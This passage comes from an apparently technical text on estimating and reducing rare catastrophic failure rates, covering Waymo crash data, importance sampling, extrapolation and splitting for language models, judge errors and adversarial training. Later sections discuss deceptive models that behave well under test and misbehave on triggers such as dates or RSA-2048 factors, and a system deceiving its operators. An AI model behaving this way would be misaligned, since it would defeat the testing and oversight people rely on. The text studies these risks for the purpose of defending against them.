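Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in several American cities by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records of human driving in the same areas, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

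| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Crashes: Waymo / expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 180 / 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 / 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 / 58 |

The first two rows include so many crashes that chance cannot explain the difference. The third includes only about three Waymo crashes, but that is also enough to rule out chance. With three observed events, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, far below the human benchmark of 58. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have clearly fewer crashes with serious injuries, although the exact reduction is uncertain.

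Fatal crashes alone do not yet support a conclusion. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. Even if there had been none, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million, just above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. In fact there has been at least one. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes how a human driver at 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars and killed an occupant of one, which then bumped a Waymo. One fatal crash raises the bound to about 1.75. (The comparison is rough, since the human figure counts people killed on all American roads, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets.)

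In an independent check, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents that a human driver would not normally report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

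Critics mostly dispute the benchmark. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. He adds that a good overall rate may hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snow and that its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. However, the benchmark for serious injuries is not corrected for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

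A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion for New York, putting Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. According to Changing Lanes, the crash at 98 miles an hour makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, leaving that one out reduces the ratio to 1, and the 95% interval for the original ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4. Such a small sample can't show whether Waymo is more or less dangerous than these drivers. The report's comparison with professional drivers is still a reasonable one to make, and Waymo's figures leave it open because they compare its cars with everyone on the road.

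### Planning a test

A tester should make the following choices before the first trial:

1. Set the tolerable rate p₀ from the harm that the owner and the public can accept. In the running example this could be the break-even rate or the much lower rate that keeps the chance of a catastrophe in one deployment to 1%.
2. Choose the confidence C. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, but then a system exactly at the tolerable rate passes half the time.
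3. Decide how many failures, k, the system may have and still pass.
4. Calculate the number of trials n from

Σ C(n, i) × p₀^i × (1 − p₀)^(n−i) = 1 − C

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With k = 0 and 95% confidence, this is the equation behind the 3/n bound.

Allowing some failures makes the test longer but gives a good system a better chance of passing. For the break-even rate in the running example at 95% confidence, the options are:

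| Catastrophes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if twice as safe as break-even | If five times as safe | If twenty times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 22% | 55% | 86% |
| 1 | 24 million | 31% | 75% | 98% |
| 3 | 39 million | 46% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 85 million | 77% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Allowing three catastrophes seems reasonable for a system that is probably about five times safer than break-even. The catastrophes have to be simulated, or someone has to be ready to prevent them, because at 5 million each even a successful test could cost 15 million. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, which the tester has to check separately. If the test is impractically long, methods that estimate small probabilities from fewer samples may help.

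The tester must set the number of allowed failures before the results start to come in. Suppose the plan was 15 million trials with no failures allowed, but one trial fails and the tester extends the test to 24 million trials with one failure allowed. A system exactly at break-even now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that chance again.

If developers update the system midway, the count should go back to zero, even when the update only repairs the fault that caused a failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may be. If the developers can show that the update did not raise the catastrophe rate, the tester may keep the earlier trials, but must keep the earlier failures too. A tester who kept 14 million clean trials and dropped the one failure would be selecting the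 favourable data.

A system that changes often can't accumulate much evidence if the count restarts with each change. Koopman warns that each software update, perhaps as often as weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months, or nearly 4 million a week. If the count restarted every week, a week without a fatal crash would support an upper bound of about 76 per 100 million miles, 70 times the human fatality rate. The full 271 million miles are good evidence about the average safety of all the versions that drove them, but they apply to the next version only if the developers have separate evidence that it's no more dangerous.

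## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

Direct sampling is slow because only the failures carry much information about the failure rate. If the rate is P, the share of failures in n independent trials has a relative standard error of about

1/√(nP)

so estimating the rate to within about 10% takes 100/P trials. In the running example that is 100 million decisions, and at the break-even rate it would be 500 million. Several methods need far fewer trials, but each one replaces the missing observations with an assumption about failures that nobody has seen.

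### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of an outcome x in real use and q(x) its probability under the substitute distribution, called the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

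Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, but the sum on the right is an average over draws from q. With k such draws, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Its expected value is exactly P, provided that the proposal gives a positive probability to every failure that can occur in use.

Suppose the tester in the running example has a simulator in which dangerous inputs occur once in 100 decisions instead of once in a million. Each simulated catastrophe then has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 simulated decisions the tester sees about 100 catastrophes, and the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is about 10%. Direct sampling would need 10,000 times as many trials to match that.

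An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal P, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P, but a good one approximates it by making failures common without changing which failures are typical.

The weights also depend on p(x), so the tester has to know it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, so anyone with full access to the model can calculate p(x) exactly. Someone testing driverless cars has to estimate how often each traffic situation occurs, and any error in that estimate causes an error in the weights.

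Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the method to estimate how often a model answers a given request harmfully. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without adding tricks to get round a model's refusals. For each of five models, they generated one "greedy" answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

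| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would therefore have missed most of the requests that can produce harm.

Angell and colleagues used as the proposal a copy of each model, altered to give harmful answers more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but moves the copy further from the original, which makes the importance weights more uneven and the estimate noisier. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration, then drew 1,000 answers per request. Most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.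 Five hundred samples were enough for rates near one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

In a further test, another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the refusals. Rewording one request to Phi-4 without changing its meaning raised the estimated rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The rate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate in use, where people ask for the same thing in many ways.

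### Extrapolating to more requests

Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose failure rate is at most τ. If requests are independent draws, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a rate above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst rates among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also fails when n is much larger than the test set. If no test request has a rate above τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, and the predicted chance of a rate above τ is zero for every n.

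To go further, one has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define Q(n) as the failure rate that only one request in n exceeds, and assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−κ)

where C and κ are positive constants. They give each request the score −ln(−ln p), where p is its failure rate, and plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. Under the assumed law the plot is a straight line at the high end, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

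Suppose one request in 100 has a failure rate above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10^−6. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, when the requests are ten times rarer. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold step, it will be 4.5 for one request in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000, which is a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000. This forecast is sensitive to the starting values. If the first rate were 10^−7.5 instead of 10^−8, the forecast would be about a third as large.

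The law comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel family, has the straight-line tail. Jones and colleagues have no proof that failure rates belong to this family. They chose it by analogy with how a language model's training loss falls with more computation.

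The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to predict the highest failure rate among tens of thousands of others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Even so, fitting only the tail worked better than fitting a log-normal curve to all the data, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

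The forecast breaks down when the worst requests are of a different kind from those in the test. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses an unusual style that is much more likely to cause a failure. A sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none, and the fitted line then describes only the ordinary requests. The forecast also breaks down if people change their requests after seeing what works, and Jones and colleagues leave such distribution shift out of their study. In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test on sampled answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would fail more than half the time.

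The method also works only if failure rates vary smoothly from one input to the next. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, each input's failure rate is either 0 or 1. A test without failures then contains only zeros, so there is no trend to extend unless the tester can measure how close the system came to failing.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also extrapolate from one model to another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) considers a model that developers have trained further to make a particular failure rarer. The differences between the earlier and later versions show which outputs the extra training made less likely. Reversing those differences produces a series of models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. A number z gives each model's place in the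 series. It is −1 for the later version, 0 for the earlier one and positive for models that fail more often than either.

They pick one point z* where failures are common and draw 1,024 outputs there. The share of failures gives the rate P(z*), and the same failures also show how fast the rate changes. Since the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing outputs, the slope of its logarithm is the average slope over the failures:

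g = average of d ln p_z(y)/dz over the failing outputs y

The models' token probabilities are enough to calculate this. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, the rate at any other point is

P(z) = P(z*) × e^(g(z − z*))

In one case, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at z* = 4.5, which is 5.5 steps from the model of interest. With a slope of 1.5, the estimated failure rate of that model would be 12% × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. With a slope of 1.7, it would be about 1 in 100,000, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

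The failures were mostly insecure code, such as a comparison of secret passwords whose running time can leak information about them. Of 41 estimated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, including rates of a few in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of samples to measure directly. The line bends as the failure rate approaches 100%, so the researchers choose z* below that point, using a preliminary scan that needs no failure labels. All the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, and it is unclear how straight the line stays for longer outputs.

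### Splitting and reallocating samples

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The tester chooses a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failure, for example how close a car comes to hitting something, and a series of levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K, where reaching the last level is a failure. Then

P = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

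At each level, the tester discards the samples below it and copies the rest. The tester then varies the copies at random, keeping them at or above that level, and counts how many reach the next level.

Splitting can estimate a rate of one in a million as the product of six factors of 1/10, one for each level. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, the tester would use 6,000 samples and get a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million decisions for the same error. In practice, the samples include copies that resemble one another, which makes the error larger. Splitting also saves no samples when a failure has no near misses. For example, a software fault that crashes a car on one particular date does not bring the car closer to a crash on the days before.

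*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers. The method starts many answers with equal weights, stops after a few tokens, and groups the answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each group then gets about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight. Suppose 10 answers out of 1,000 seem more likely than the rest to end in failure. The method replaces these 10, whose total weight is 0.01, with 500 copies that weigh 0.00002 each, and reduces the other 990 to 500 that weigh 0.00198 each. The model then continues all 1,000 answers, and the process repeats. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

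Every token comes from the original model, so no proposal is needed. The estimate is correct on average whatever the grouping, because copying never changes the expected weight of any partial answer. But the grouping determines how much the estimate varies. Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on a small model that writes children's stories, where about 1.24 in 100,000 stories were toxic after a certain opening. The best grouping, which used the model's internal representations early in the story and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient, and random grouping less than a fifth.

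With the best grouping, the average over 40 runs was 1.29 in 100,000, only 4% above the reference. Single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. Even the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, so the close agreement was partly luck. Liu and colleagues' version of the importance sampling method from Angell and colleagues varied more than direct sampling would have with the same number of samples. That result comes from one prompt and a competing team, but it shows that a saving of 10 to 20 times does not hold in every case.

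Researchers studied rare failures in other learned systems before they studied them in language models. Jones and colleagues cite an example from autonomous driving, the 2018 paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, in which Uesato and colleagues used an adversarial approach to uncover catastrophic failures.

### Estimates from a model's internals

All the methods above need to produce failures, or something close to them. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) proposed estimating the failure rate from the structure of the model, without finding an input that causes a failure. One motive was the possibility of a deceptive model, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model might fail so rarely in tests that no search finds a failure, but its failure rate could still be so much higher than a harmless model's that even a rough estimate might distinguish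 them.

The proposal treats the model M and a catastrophe detector C as one large neural network whose output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers, the activations, into another. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the resulting distribution of activations at each layer. In the simplest version, every distribution is normal, with its mean and covariance chosen to match the output of the layer before. The estimated catastrophe rate is the probability that the last distribution assigns to the output 1.

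The method can in principle produce extremely small estimates. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only when 20 features of the model are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the alarm rate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, if they are independent, but 1/100 if they always occur together. Assuming independence can change the estimate by a factor of 10^38, and the assumption is least plausible in a deceptive model, where a single decision to cause harm could activate all the features at once. In experiments, the Alignment Research Center had not beaten importance sampling.

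Wu and Hilton, two researchers from that project, later created a benchmark in which a small language model receives a random series of tokens, and the rare event is that it ranks a particular target token as the most probable next one. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu tried splitting on this benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations and used the margin by which the target token beats all others as the score. A score of zero or more counts as a failure, and the levels approach zero from below.

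The rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no example of the event and so estimated the rate as zero. An earlier method, which separates the activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, avoided zeros but usually overestimated the rate. Splitting was closer to the true rate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also sampled from a fitted distribution, so some of the activations it found may not correspond to any real input.

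To compare such different errors, Parulekar and Liu introduce a scoring rule. For a true rate r and an estimate x, the penalty is

∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = r to t = x

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Multiplying the penalty by r^(a−2) makes it about the same at every rate for an estimate that is wrong by a given factor. The exponent a sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At a = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high, and at a = 2 it receives 4.8 times the penalty. The rule is proper, meaning that reporting one's honest probability minimises the expected penalty.

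The best method depended on the value of a. With a = 1.5, splitting won on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. With a = 2, the method that overestimates did better. For decisions about catastrophes, a = 2 is usually more appropriate. In the running example, underestimating the catastrophe rate tenfold makes the system look profitable, so its owner deploys it, for an expected loss of 4,000,000. If the system were ten times safer, overestimating its rate tenfold would lead the owner to turn down an expected gain of 500,000, one eighth of that loss.

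In later work by some of the same researchers, which Parulekar and Liu summarise, estimates based on a network's internals did beat direct sampling, even for rare events. The networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs, and it is not yet known whether anything similar works for trained models.

### Failures that never turn up in the sample

An importance sampling estimate can be correct on average and still be wrong in almost every run. Suppose half of the catastrophes in the running example come from a second type of input that the simulator produces only once in 100 million decisions. A tester who simulates 10,000 decisions will almost certainly see only the first type. The tester will then report about half the true rate, with an apparent error of about 14% because the sample contains about 50 catastrophes.

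The second type turns up in about one in 10,000 such tests. When it does, it has a weight of 50, and the estimate is about 5,000 times too high. The estimate is right on average over all possible tests, but no tester sees that average.

Reichherzer and colleagues found this in real data. They used the same samples to estimate 12 failure rates for longer pieces of code, once by extrapolation and once by reweighting, and compared both estimates with direct counts. They also measured coverage, the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the sampled failures. Half of the results are below.

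| Coverage | Rate from direct count | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Reweighting ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 in 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 110 in 100,000 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 390 in 100,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 19 in 100,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting was accurate only when coverage was nearly complete. In the first row, it gave 1.3% of the counted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%, so the interval did not reveal the error. Extrapolation was more accurate at low coverage because it needs only the slope, not every kind of failure. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since both were far too low in the third row. An auditor can't check coverage directly without the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

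Coverage also worsens when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate in one test from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Using the old samples, the two proposal-based methods estimated about 12 per 100,000, while the best weighted ensembles came within about 2% of the new rate.

A tester can limit the damage by drawing half of the samples from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, which rules out the enormous overestimates. Drawing these samples doesn't help the tester find failures that the proposal misses, since those still appear only at their natural rate.

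### When the judge errs more often than the system

Someone or something has to decide which outcomes are failures. If the judge catches a share d of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless outcomes, the rate of flagged outcomes is

P × d + (1 − P) × f

If P is one in a million and f is one in 10,000, flagged outcomes are about 100 times as common as real failures. More samples do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the rate of flagged outcomes, not the failure rate. Making the system 100 times safer would lower the measured rate by about 1%.

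In principle the tester can subtract the false-positive rate f, but f has to be known very precisely. Measuring an f of one in 10,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 100 million outcomes known to be harmless, as many as it would take to estimate the failure rate directly.

False alarms do particular harm in importance sampling. In the simulator from the start of this section, a real catastrophe has a weight of 1/10,000 and an ordinary decision has a weight of about 1, so one false alarm on an ordinary decision counts as much as 10,000 real catastrophes. Among 10,000 simulated decisions, the judge would flag about 100 real catastrophes and one false alarm, which would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 100 in a million. However, the simulator also makes this error easier to correct, because a person can check all the flagged cases. This check does not find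 the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, the estimate is half the true rate.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge misses. The code tests from Reichherzer and colleagues are less prone to this problem because a program checks each output against a fixed rule, but no such rule exists for most harms that people worry about.

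### Checks that stop where direct sampling stops

Researchers can confirm an estimate of a rare failure rate only by counting failures, so they have tested these methods mainly at rates high enough for counting to be practical. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared their estimate with a set of 10,000 direct samples. At a rate of one in 10,000, 37% of such sets contain no harmful answer, and the comparison excluded requests whose sets had none. They could not confirm their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request this way. By the 3/n bound, 10,000 samples without a harmful answer would show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times higher than the estimate.

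Reichherzer and colleagues likewise required at least five failures in each direct count. Parulekar and Liu could include rates as low as one in a billion because their models had at most four layers and the reference rates came from 4.3 billion random inputs. Even then, the rarest reference rates were based on about four events each, with a standard error of 48%.

An owner who wants at most a 1% chance of catastrophe in a million decisions needs a failure rate of about one in 100 million. For complete answers from a large language model, the rates in these experiments are all at least several hundred times higher. The methods may still work at one in 100 million, but the failures that remain at that rate may differ in kind from those at one in 10,000.

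A tester can partly check an estimation method by planting a failure whose rate is known. For example, the tester could make a copy of the system fail on a combination of inputs that occurs once in 100 million decisions, then have someone who does not know the combination use the method to estimate the copy's failure rate. If the estimate is far too low, the method is unsuitable for failures this rare. If it is about right, the method can find at least one kind of rare failure, though a planted failure may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

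## Searching for failures and training against them

To lower a system's failure rate, a developer can search for inputs that cause a catastrophe and train the system on them before anyone depends on it. A search that finds no such inputs is some evidence of safety, though weaker than it seems. For small systems and simple properties, a proof can sometimes replace the search.

### A model of learning with catastrophes

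The definition of a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once comes from a model of learning that Christiano proposed in 2016. In this model, a learner acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the learner observed and did. During training, the developer can consult an oracle, a person or process that decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the first real episode. The learner cannot consult the oracle while acting, because nobody has time to review every action.

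The model measures performance by the probability of a catastrophe in use and by the total reward if there is none. It keeps the two separate, as a constrained Markov decision process does, so a high reward can't make up for a high probability of catastrophe.

Christiano assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript in any environment, and the learner only has to match the best such policy. This assumption would fail if the oracle judged outcomes alone, because some environment could bring about a disaster whatever the learner did. The oracle should therefore call a transcript catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision, and only if people could reasonably expect it to handle what it observed.

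A human can be the oracle for a weak system. A more capable system might do harm that looks innocent to a person, so Christiano suggests using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the learner as the oracle. Everything below depends on whether anyone can assemble such a team, which is a separate problem.

### The hardening loop

With unlimited use of the oracle, a developer can harden any competent online learner by repeating two steps before each real episode:

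1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

The real episode starts only when the search finds nothing. The loop must end because of the learner's regret bound. In an environment where the learner received −1, a policy that is never catastrophic would have earned at least 0, so each discovery adds at least 1 to the regret. Suppose the regret over n episodes is at most 10√n. Then M discoveries in a row require M ≤ 10√M, so there can be at most 100 of them before the first real episode. In each real episode the learner may earn up to 1 more than the safe policy, which can offset one further discovery. After T real episodes, therefore,

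M ≤ Regret(M + T) + T

The loop turns an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one only because the search in step 1 is exhaustive. An episode with 20 observations, each with 10 possible values, has 10^20 possible sequences. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years, and each additional observation would multiply that time by ten.

### An adversary in place of the search

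Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which acts as the environment. Before each real episode, the two learners play a series of games. If a game ends in a catastrophe, the adversary receives a reward of +1, the developer adds the transcript to the first learner's training data with a reward of −1, and the series starts again. The real episode begins once a set number of games in a row have ended without a catastrophe. This is a form of adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model does badly and training it on them.

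The method works if the adversary finds every catastrophe that the real environment can produce. Christiano doubts that this will hold without further help. He imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then find about 23 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. The real world is much more complex than any training procedure and will present situations that the adversary never tried.

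A developer who has some idea of where the danger lies can speed up the search. In a bandit version of the problem, the learner must choose one of K policies after an exploration phase in which catastrophes do no harm, for example because they happen in a simulator. Let b be the largest reward for one decision and c the cost of a catastrophe. If the learner draws inputs as they occur in use, then to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ it needs on the order of

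K(b + c)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

samples. With the costs of the running example, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this is about 7.5 × 10^15 samples for each policy, ignoring constants.

Suppose that the learner also draws inputs from a distribution tilted towards danger, which is a guess at where each policy causes catastrophes. It weights each catastrophe as in importance sampling and caps the weighted cost at a(b + ε). Here a measures the quality of the guess: every dangerous input must have at least 1/a of the probability that it has among the policy's actual catastrophes. The number of samples is then on the order of

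K(b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

With a = 10, this is about 43,000 for each policy. The cap is harmless because a policy whose expected cost from catastrophes reaches b + ε is already worse than a perfectly safe one, and the capped cost is still high enough to rule it out.

The reduction is very large, but it depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know how often each input occurs in use, at least one policy must be perfectly safe, and the guess must cover the dangerous inputs of every policy. If the guess completely misses one kind of dangerous input, a is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

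### An early test with injured characters

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried adversarial training on a deliberately harmless task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, was meant to block any sentence that introduced a new physical injury to a character. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

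The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples, adding 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

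To judge the result, the researchers measured how long contractors took to find a new failure. They also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
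| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, and performance on ordinary examples did not get worse. The low error rate came mostly from a very cautious threshold. The final classifier blocked anything with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%, and so rejected about a quarter of all harmless examples. Human raters still liked the filtered stories about as well as the unfiltered ones. A filter for medical advice or computer code might become useless if it rejected that much.

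The ordinary test was too small to show whether training lowered the failure rate. Two misses correspond to about 3 failures per 100,000 accepted examples, almost 30 times the catastrophe rate in the running example. Detecting a halving of the failure rate would take at least 15,000 injuries, about six times as many as the test contained.

A few months later, Redwood Research, where the team worked, published a much less favourable assessment. It had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, but failures still turned up in random samples. With the tool, a researcher needed only about 40 minutes to write a sentence that the classifier missed, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below the threshold.

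Redwood suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been cut the day before. Training on these did little to prevent blatant failures. The classifier also never learned to detect the attacks well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held out for validation, although most of them described injuries.

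Redwood doesn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, since the models were small and the team updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks. It recommends training on the worst failures, retraining after each small batch of new ones, and choosing tasks in which a catastrophe requires skill. An injury classifier can fail by misreading a sentence, but a system needs skill to break into its own datacentre and feed the operators false data. Catastrophes that require skill might be much easier for a system to avoid, because it only has to refrain from attempting them.

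Angell and colleagues' counts show that rare failures also persist in newer and larger language models. The counts don't compare models before and after adversarial training, so they can't show how much it helps.

Excellent average performance also does not guarantee that an adversary will find no failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The attacking program used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. KataGo's developers had strong reason to make it hard to exploit, since Go is played against an opponent, but it still had failures that an attacker could find.

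### What a failed search proves

If an adversary searches for failures and finds none, the 3/n bound does not apply, no matter how many inputs were tried. The bound requires independent draws from the inputs the system meets in use, and the adversary chose the inputs instead. The search shows only that this adversary, with these resources, could not construct an input that causes a failure.

Christiano gives the extreme example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. The model can check a candidate pair in a fraction of a second by multiplying, but finding the pair is far beyond the adversary's ability. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not make it fail. If someone later published the factors, they could appear in the model's input during use and cause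 it to fail then.

The example is contrived, but many conditions are easier to recognise than to fake. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a deceptive model that looks for signs that training is over. It could rely on the date, if its training data made the date easy to infer, or on any other detail that the developers can't reproduce convincingly.

The same essay also considers a deceptive model that can't tell training from use and therefore misbehaves at random. Suppose it fails with probability r at each decision, and the developers reject it if it fails even once in m test decisions. The chance that it passes the test and then fails at least once in n decisions in use is

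(1 − r)^m × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

If the test is as long as the deployment, the chance that a system passes and then causes a catastrophe is at most 25%, whatever r is. The system in the running example comes close to this limit, with a 23% chance after a test of a million decisions. If the test is 99 times as long as the deployment, the chance is at most 0.37%. A long enough test thus protects against failures that occur at random, even if the model could choose the rate, but not against failures triggered by something that never appears in the test.

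### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

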